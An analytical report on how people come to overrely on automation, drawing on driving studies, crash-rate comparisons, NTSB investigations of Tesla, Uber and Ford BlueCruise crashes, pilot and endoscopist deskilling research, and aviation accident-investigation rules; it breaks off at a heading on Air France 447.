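Researchers use cameras in cars and records from hospitals to study how people use automation after weeks or years of practice, when a mistake can hurt someone. But they don't control who uses the system or when. Drivers decide whether to buy partial automation, and they mostly switch it on where driving is easy. US interstates carried 26% of all miles driven in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes, according to figures in *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024). Crashes per mile were about 68% lower on interstates than elsewhere, so a system with no effect on safety would seem to prevent about two-thirds of crashes if people used it only on interstates.

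### Four explanations for the same lapse

A driver who reads a message while the car steers may trust the car too much. Or she may know the risk but find the message more interesting than the road, or be too tired to concentrate. A doctor who misses a growth after years of using detection software may have lost some skill at finding growths. A video clip or patient record looks much the same whichever explanation is correct, but the timing of lapses can help to distinguish them.

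| Explanation | When lapses should appear | What should happen with the automation off |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | As confidence grows, or at once if a name or reputation created it | Lapses stop, because the person knows that nothing is helping |
| Distraction | Whenever something competes for attention | Lapses continue, unless the automation had made time for them |
| Fatigue | Late in a drive or shift | Lapses continue until the person rests |
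| Lost skill | After months or years with little practice | Lapses continue or get worse |

Overtrust and distraction are hard to tell apart, because automation gives a driver time to use a phone even if she understands the car's limits. Researchers therefore have to find out what drivers believe as well as what they do.

### Filming drivers on ordinary roads

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* compared where drivers looked just before and after they switched Autopilot off, in 290 non-emergency cases on motorways. The two periods were only seconds apart, so the driver and the road stayed the same. Drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. Of their glances down or at the centre screen that were unrelated to driving, 22% lasted more than two seconds. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of automation, since drivers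 often take over because they are about to do something that requires them to look at the road.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* also reports that when 16 Tesla owners switched on Autopilot on free-flowing motorways, their glances down and at the centre screen increased immediately, and hands-free driving rose by 32%. Fatigue can't explain a change that quick. The owners already knew their cars, so the result doesn't show how the habit began.

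The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvos to volunteers who were new to partial automation to see how their habits developed. The cars had Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car centred in its lane. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. That ratio is so high partly because people seldom let go of the wheel when driving manually.

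The growth in disengagement fits the theory that trust builds through trouble-free use, but *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a later Volvo study, found that one group was highly distracted from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that this group was distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on, throughout the month. These drivers had no long record of trouble-free use behind them. They may have trusted the system too much before they started, or simply used the free time for other things.

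### Learning the timing of the alarm

Most cars with partial automation try to detect inattention and interrupt it. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people for a month as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None of them had used partial automation before. The car's Autopilot checked for force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, the screen flashed blue and showed an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car sounded tones, then slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

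The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. Over the weeks, they triggered more initial alerts but let fewer of them escalate.

| Alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First alert only | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. Around first alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before the alarm became unpleasant. What they learned about the alarm may be accurate, but it doesn't help them predict when the steering or braking will fail.

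Sixteen alert sequences ended in a lockout, with Autopilot disabled. Nine of these occurred in the first week and one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues regard the quicker responses as evidence that strong safeguards can lead people to drive more safely. But 12 of the 16 lockouts involved one driver, so they provide little evidence of how most people respond to a lockout.

Alert counts are also a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first alerts where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it. In others, drivers silenced the alert with a knee. IIHS president David Harkey said that people who are taught that paying attention means nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly, though it can also have technical faults, as in the Ford crashes of 2024.

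A month of filming captures few failures. If Autopilot failed once every 3,300 miles, like the hypothetical car in the earlier calculation, the 14 drivers would have experienced about four failures in total. Such studies can show that people stop watching, but researchers need data from far more driving to learn how often someone gets hurt as a result.

### What owners believe and what names suggest

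For IIHS, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 600 regular users of three partial automation systems in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*. Fifty-three per cent of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users also thought that doing other things while driving was safer with the system on, which suggests that some distraction results from what they believe about the car. That belief is overtrust only if it is false, which a survey of users can't establish.

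The gap between brands could reflect their names, their design or their customers. Super Cruise, for example, allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel, while the other two systems did not. In *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of IIHS isolated the effect of the name by asking more than 2,000 drivers about systems identified only by name. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of four other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

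Many respondents must have known that Autopilot belonged to Tesla, so their answers in Teoh's survey may have reflected the company's reputation as well as the name. An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided that problem by using invented names. Researchers described the same system to some people as "AutonoDrive" and to others as "DriveAssist", and the AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate what the system could do. But they had also heard more about its benefits and less about its limits, so the name may account for only part of the difference. California now restricts names and advertising that imply a partially automated car can drive itself.

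### Comparing crash rates

A comparison of crash rates should show the net effect of any crashes the automation prevents and any extra crashes caused by drivers who stop watching. In a study for IIHS, Cicchino compared crash rates using police-reported crashes in 17 US states from 2013 to 2022. The study covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017.

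Cicchino compared cars that had both partial automation and crash-avoidance features with cars that had only crash-avoidance features. A comparison with cars that had neither would have been misleading, because any difference in crashes could have come from the crash-avoidance features. For example, Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, which intervenes briefly when a collision is imminent, had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on motorways than Rogues without either. She controlled for state, model, model year, and the driver's age and gender, and counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent.

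She also looked at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation. A real benefit from the automation should be large on motorways and nearly absent on these roads.

| Crash rate compared with crash-avoidance features alone | Motorways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Nissan Rogue, lane-departure crashes | 25% lower | 31% lower |
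| BMW and Mini, lane-departure crashes | 11% lower, not significant | No significant difference |

The Rogue seemed to benefit most where its automation was probably off. Cicchino suggests that better headlights or more careful buyers may explain the difference. The Rogue's advantage in lane-departure crashes was larger after dark, which fits the headlights explanation.

Low use is another reason to doubt that the automation produced the Rogue's lower motorway rates. A system cuts the motorway crash rate by about the share of motorway miles it is on for, multiplied by the share of crashes it prevents during those miles. In one trial that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers had Pilot Assist on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If a system was on for 20% of miles and prevented every crash during them, it would cut motorway crashes by only about 20%, less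 than the 25% or 26% in the table. Rogue owners may have used their system more, but Cicchino had no data on use.

The same dilution can hide harm. If a system raised crash risk by half while on, and was on for 20% of miles, the overall crash rate would rise by only 10%. The BMW estimate is compatible with anything from 32% fewer lane-departure crashes to 17% more. It is also consistent with a system that prevents some crashes but causes as many others by making drivers inattentive.

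Cicchino's check on slow roads also has a weakness, because she knew how far the cars travelled but not on which roads. If people who bought the automation did more of their driving on motorways, the calculation would understate its benefit there and show a false benefit on slow roads. She concludes, with suitable caution, that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so buyers should regard it as a convenience.

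Other comparisons she reviews had similar results. One found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. In another, Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving and found that much of Autopilot's apparent advantage was due to where people used it. Insurance claims for BMWs with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control did not fall further when the cars also had partial automation. These were all early systems, and newer ones may do better or worse.

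The possible reduction in crashes is small, because rear-end and unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates made up 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021. Crash-avoidance features also already prevent some crashes of these types.

### Pilots' skills after years of automation

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than drivers, and they must be able to fly without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising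 failed instruments.

Pilots who more often thought about unrelated things while the automation flew did worse on these mental tasks. Supervising automation may therefore preserve skill if the pilot follows what it is doing. But weaker skill could also be the cause, since a pilot who finds navigation hard may let their mind wander more readily. Casner and colleagues had no measurements from before the pilots' years with automation, so they couldn't show how much skill had faded.

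Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found more evidence of decline in manual control. They randomly selected 126 airline pilots, both captains and first officers, to fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots deviated more from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. This doesn't contradict Casner's result, because a pilot can fly less precisely than a colleague and still fly acceptably. But long-haul pilots make few landings a month whether or not they use an autopilot, so automation is only one possible cause of their lack of practice.

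The pilots in these simulators knew that they had to fly the aircraft themselves, so their mistakes can't have come from leaving the work to the automation. The results give some support to Bainbridge's warning about fading skills, most strongly for skills that pilots neither practise nor rehearse mentally.

### Endoscopists without their software

A widely discussed Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), reported a loss of skill among doctors. It examined records from four centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021, after which the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists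 had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The results for patients examined with AI suggest that lost skill may not explain the whole decline. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the Polish endoscopists had become worse only at working without AI, detection with it should have been around 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than before the centres began using the software, though that decrease was not statistically significant. Either the software was unusually weak in these centres, or something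 reduced detection both with and without AI.

Workload is one possible explanation for the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. Busier endoscopists may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but this can't be checked because the study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the endoscope. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important. Patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The largest decreases were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, where some decline was likely by chance alone.

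Overreliance could also have reduced detection on days both with and without AI, if endoscopists had begun to search less carefully and wait for the software to mark something. Budzyń and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. They also suggest that trials may have exaggerated the value of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already become worse.

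A large US trial of AI avoided this problem. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected veterans' facilities that received the software with 97 that did not. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The gain can't be explained by the software having impaired doctors in the comparison group, because their facilities hadn't received it. The reported results don't show how well doctors who used the software would do without it.

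*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
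| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. In the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate was 31% lower, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely among the Norwegians, though a smaller one is possible. The two studies also measured detection differently and used different software.

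Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A careless habit might disappear once the software is gone, while a lost skill should take time to recover. If the Polish decline was real, the Norwegian result suggests that it came from habit. The experienced Norwegians may also never have formed the habit, since AI didn't improve their detection and they may have paid it little attention.

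Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* that Japanese endoscopists who alternated between rooms with and without AI for three years did not get worse at unaided detection. This is evidence against both explanations, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a modest decline.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest from the same Japanese data that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% of findings without AI and 0.7% with it, and high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% and 3.0%. The counts in the Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* match these percentages only if they are shares of lesions, not patients. If so, finding more small polyps with AI would lower both percentages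 even if doctors missed nothing. The two groups had equal numbers of patients and similar counts of high-grade adenomas, 79 without AI and 72 with it. The difference in cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. The Japanese team attributes it to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients, and notes that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so doctors would seldom need software to find them.

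How much doctors rely on the software may depend on their experience. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise*. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while mid-career doctors treated the software as a second pair of eyes and learned to ignore its false alarms. Most late-career doctors had stopped using it. The groups were too small to show how common each habit is. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, the veterans in the Polish study were among the doctors least likely to become dependent on AI within three months, and it is not yet known how the trainees, who welcome it most, will work after ten years with it.

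## Investigations of crashes with driving automation

Unlike researchers who film drivers, crash investigators start with a failure that hurt someone and work backwards to its causes. In the United States, the most detailed investigations of crashes with driving automation come from the NTSB, an independent federal agency that also investigates air accidents. It examines only a small selection of road crashes. For each one, it determines a probable cause, lists contributing factors and recommends changes. It can't compel anyone to make those changes. NHTSA has the power to set vehicle standards and order recalls, while the NTSB can only grade each response in public, for example as "Open—Unacceptable Response", and repeat its recommendation after the next crash.

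### Four Tesla crashes

Between 2016 and 2019, the NTSB investigated four crashes of Teslas with Autopilot on, and it found overreliance in all of them.

| Crash | What the car hit | Finding about the driver | What else the NTSB faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 | A truck crossing the highway | Inattentive because of overreliance | The truck driver, who failed to yield, and Autopilot's design, which allowed long inattention |
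| Culver City, California, 2018 | A fire truck standing in the lane | Inattentive and overreliant | Autopilot's design, for the same reason |
| Mountain View, California, 2018 | A highway barrier, after Autopilot steered out of the lane | Distracted, probably by a phone game, and overreliant | Autopilot's steering and its weak monitoring of the driver |
| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019 | A truck crossing the highway | Inattentive because of overreliance | The truck driver, Tesla for allowing Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and NHTSA for not checking safeguards |

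Before the Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Autopilot stayed on even though the driver ignored the wheel for almost the whole trip.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's automated system was meant to do all the driving, and Uber employed an operator to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had programmed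 the system to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo car's built-in emergency braking while the system was driving.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and prosecutors later charged her. But the NTSB also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The remaining operator had to watch for rare failures for hours, a job Bainbridge thought people could not do well.

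### Five seconds in San Antonio

The cars in the two Ford crashes of 2024 had a more advanced way of checking the driver's attention. BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, has a hands-free mode for selected highways, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car issues an alert, followed by more urgent ones, and eventually brakes.

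On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and the crash killed the Honda's driver. His blood alcohol level was about four times the legal standard for intoxication, but investigators couldn't determine why he had stopped. The Ford driver had a clear view of the lane for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. A woman driving ahead of him had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

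The Ford driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds. The times in the table's first column are calculated from the durations that the NTSB lists.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Duration | Alert timer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s or more |
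| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | Back to zero |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | Back to zero |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | Back to zero |

He spent 1.0 second of the five seconds looking at the road. One passage of the NTSB's report gives the total as 0.4 seconds, which seems to be the length of the longest single glance. Ford's system restarted its five-second count whenever it detected a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. The recorder took five readings a second, so a single reading of his eyes on the road was enough to restart the count. The count never got near five seconds, and the system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, until he hit the Honda.

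Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for hours without an alert, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time. Such short glances are of little use to a driver who doesn't expect a hazard. In a laboratory study cited by the NTSB, people saw brief road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

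The driver had also received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for five or eight seconds. The recorded data establish only that he looked away for at least ten of the last 30 seconds. The NTSB concludes that it was 14 to 20 seconds because it adds both periods in full to the four seconds in the table, but the first period began before the last 30 seconds.

Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, requires a stricter system for its top ratings, one that warns a driver who looks away for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road restarts the count, and none of the three glances in the table would have restarted it. The surviving data don't show whether he had looked at the road for two full seconds shortly before the crash, so it is unclear whether the system would have warned him before it happened.

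The driver may have been fatigued rather than distracted. A photograph taken two seconds before impact appears to show his left eye closed and his right eye partly open. But he was in the middle of his 1.6-second look at the screen, and may have lowered his eyelids to see it. The NTSB found no other evidence of fatigue.

### Four factors in Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The drivers of both stationary cars died. The NTSB named four factors in the Ford driver's failure to respond, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

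The driver's intoxication is well documented. Investigators estimated from a hospital sample taken three and a half hours after the crash that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. A laboratory also found the active ingredient of cannabis, but no document records when that sample was taken, so it is weak evidence of her state while driving.

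The driver's speed is certain because the car recorded it. She was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Given the road's curve and crest, she could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, a distance that takes five seconds to cover at her speed and almost eight at the limit.

The driver was probably using a phone. The monitoring camera classed her as looking at the windshield for all of the last five seconds before the crash, but its photograph shows a dark rectangular object in her left hand near the top of the steering wheel. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators couldn't examine the phone for other activity. They therefore put another driver in the same position in an identical car and had him look at a phone held above the wheel. The system classed him as looking at the road every time, because it could detect his eyes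 but not the phone blocking his view.

Overreliance has the weakest support. The NTSB inferred it from the way the driver held her phone, which avoided alerts, and from an alert 26 seconds before the crash. But it never interviewed her and couldn't establish whether she was familiar with BlueCruise. She may not have known that the camera had a blind spot. Drunk drivers also use phones in cars without automation. She was relying on BlueCruise to steer while she held a phone in front of her on a curve at 72 mph, but that doesn't show what she believed the system could do.

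A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford may also have hidden the stopped cars. It swerved around them shortly before the crash, but investigators couldn't tell when. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the Ford driver had adequate opportunity to react. Its argument is most convincing for a sober driver at 45 mph. At 72 mph, with the Genesis in front, even an attentive driver might have had much less than five seconds to react.

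### Why the cars did not brake

Neither Ford vehicle braked before impact, partly because of a deliberate choice by Ford. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it has trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or a road sign. Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid sudden braking for hazards that weren't there, which could cause crashes behind the car.

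Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that remained on in both cars. It acts only when combined radar and camera data reach the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia, the combined system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, until 1.8 seconds before impact. For the next second or so it registered nothing ahead. It detected a stationary vehicle about 15 metres away 0.4 seconds before impact, but with zero confidence. The camera alone never identified a threat. A collision warning was requested within the last 0.2 seconds. Even full braking from the moment of detection would have reduced the speed by less than 10 mph.

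In the San Antonio crash, the module that would have stored this information recorded nothing. Investigators therefore relied on the Philadelphia data and on Ford, which said it wouldn't expect the current generation of such systems to recognise a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Safety tests had not covered that situation, and the highest speed in the relevant tests with a stopped car was about 50 mph.

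Ford's owner's manual did not disclose the 65 mph restriction. It warned that adaptive cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it also indicated that emergency braking worked up to the car's maximum speed. The NTSB infers from the San Antonio driver's nearly 12,000 miles of experience that he understood BlueCruise's limitations. He probably knew that he had to watch the road. But he had no obvious way to learn that his car would not slow for a stopped vehicle at 75 mph, so he could hardly take that limit into account when deciding how much to trust the system.

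### How much the recorders captured

The Fords had several recorders, but none of them covered both the automation and the driver for more than a few seconds before impact.

| Recorder | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module (speed, pedals, steering) | Last 5 s | Last 5 s |
| Driver-monitoring module (gaze) | Last 5 s | Last 5 s |
| BlueCruise module (sensors, warnings, road images) | Nothing | Last 2 s |
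| Continuous data sent to Ford | Stopped 5 min 30 s before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Gaze alerts sent to Ford | Last entry 6 s before impact | Last entry 23 s before impact |

US rules do not require cars to record data on partial automation. A 2024 amendment lengthened the required recording of basic data such as speed from 5 to 20 seconds but did not add data on automation. The NTSB needed Ford to decode the BlueCruise data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier to read the gaze data. Without this help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of both crashes late and by chance.

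Investigators also could not interview the San Antonio driver, who declined through his lawyer, and Google had not supplied records for his second phone despite several subpoena requests. Conclusions about a driver's trust therefore rest largely on a few seconds of data about where the driver looked.

### Katy and the problem with first reports

Recorded data can also correct first reports, as after the fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026. The Next Web's *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home* presented it as an Autopilot crash, based on the driver's statement to police. According to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*, a Tesla vice-president then wrote that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and reached 73 mph.

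In July, the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirmed that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, although he was right that he had switched it on. The street had a 30 mph speed limit, according to Shepardson's *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026).

The pedal data alone don't show whether the driver lost consciousness, pressed the wrong pedal by mistake or pressed it deliberately. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Police arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July. By mid-July he had not entered a plea, and a court was due to arraign him in August, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed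 accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause, NHTSA was also investigating, and the victim's family had sued Tesla.

First reports can be wrong in other ways. After a Tesla crashed in Spring, Texas, in 2021, local police said nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB examined the steering wheel and the recorder data and found that the seat had been occupied. In San Antonio, the woman who avoided the Honda told the NTSB that its tail and hazard lights were off. Police video and a stretched filament in one of the bulbs later indicated that at least some of the lights had probably been on.

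### What investigators can infer from a crash

Investigators can measure where a driver looked, but they have to infer overreliance. The NTSB defines overreliance as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it isn't designed. By that definition, almost anyone who misses an obvious hazard with a Level 2 system on has overrelied on it, so the term describes what the driver did without explaining why. Moray and Inagaki made a similar objection to the word "complacency". The San Antonio driver might have looked at his navigation screen just as often in a car without automation, and no crash report can show whether he would have.

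A second weakness is that investigators study only crashes. Suppose 80 of 100 drivers who crashed with partial automation on had looked away in the last five seconds. If 80% of drivers using the system look away during any comparable five seconds, looking away is not associated with crashing. If only 20% do, the odds of a crash are (80/20) ÷ (20/80) = 16 times as high for those who look away. Crash files contain the first percentage but not the second, which has to come from filming ordinary trips, and they can't show how often the same reliance ends safely. Alerts were routine among the Tesla drivers whom Mueller and colleagues filmed, so an alert shortly before a crash may be nothing unusual, though those alerts concerned the steering wheel, not the eyes.

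Shepardson reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 of Tesla crashes in which driver assistance was suspected to be in use, and that about two dozen people died in those crashes. The NTSB has examined far fewer crashes in depth and didn't choose them at random, so the share in which it finds overreliance is not an estimate of how common overreliance is in crashes generally.

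These objections don't apply to the NTSB's findings about the equipment. One crash and one test were enough to show that a 0.2-second glance restarts Ford's timer and that its camera can mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. Both faults lie in the design, so they affect every car with the same system, whatever its driver believes. Yet the NTSB included neither in the probable cause or contributing factors of the two Ford crashes. Its headline finding in both cases is that the driver failed to respond, and the fact that the monitoring system classed both drivers as attentive appears only further into the report.

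### What became of the recommendations

In its 2026 report, the NTSB also reviewed earlier recommendations, some of them nine years old.

| Recommendation | Recipient | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Define and record the data needed to understand crashes with automation (2017) | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | Closed as unacceptable and replaced |
| Require standard reports of crashes and of miles driven with automation (2017) | NHTSA | Closed as unacceptable and replaced, though the Standing General Order meets part of it |
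| Find a better way than steering force to detect inattention (2017) | Six carmakers | Still open, with acceptable responses from five |
| Develop standards for driver monitoring, then require them (2020) | NHTSA | Closed as acceptable and replaced, because research is under way |
| Help to develop those standards (2020) | SAE International | Closed as unacceptable, with no response |
| Require technology that detects drunk drivers (2022) | NHTSA | Repeated |

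NHTSA did not adopt the standard, despite the "closed as acceptable" status. The United States still has no performance requirements for driver monitoring, whereas the European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. NHTSA also missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule on technology to prevent drunk driving.

Some of the NTSB's ideas are in use even though no law requires them. Ford restricts hands-free driving to mapped highways and monitors drivers' eyes, as the NTSB had recommended to other companies before Ford sold such systems. The NTSB now wants Ford to count repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding. These requests cover only new vehicles. The NTSB has also asked NHTSA to require better monitoring and recording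 in all new cars with Level 2 systems.

A new federal standard for automatic emergency braking may better protect drivers who look away from the road. From September 2029, most new cars must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least begin braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph, as in the San Antonio crash, would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

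## Accident investigation and voluntary reporting in aviation

The recorders in the two Fords kept five seconds of data on where the driver was looking. An airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least 25 hours of data on speed, control movements and automation modes, and a second recorder captures what the pilots say. International rules require airliners to carry both recorders and countries to investigate accidents and publish their findings. Pilots also file confidential reports about mistakes that did no harm.

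### How an international investigation works

Under ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, through an authority independent of its aviation regulator. It notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country. Each may send a representative, with advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. Boeing's engineers therefore help to investigate crashes of Boeing aircraft. They know the aircraft in detail, but their employer has a stake in the findings.

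The investigator in charge controls the wreckage and the recorders. The other countries have 30 days to comment on the draft report, or 60 if they ask for more time. The lead country must either amend the draft to reflect a comment or, if the commenting country prefers, attach the comment to the report. Investigators can recommend changes before they finish, and a country that receives a recommendation has 90 days to explain what it will do or why it will do nothing. As with the NTSB's recommendations on cars, the investigators can't force anyone to follow their recommendations.

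Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical information and investigators' opinions outside accident investigations. A country can release them for another purpose, such as a trial, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Witnesses therefore have no guarantee that their statements will stay confidential. The Annex 13 restrictions do not cover raw data from the flight data recorder.

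Some investigations never produce a full public report. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, accidents in conflict zones or with suspected hostile acts account for a disproportionate share of these cases. ICAO has approved guidance, applicable from 23 November 2028, that a country with a conflict of interest may hand the investigation to another country or invite outside observers. These steps are optional, so a government whose own forces shot down an airliner could still investigate itself.

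### Air France 447

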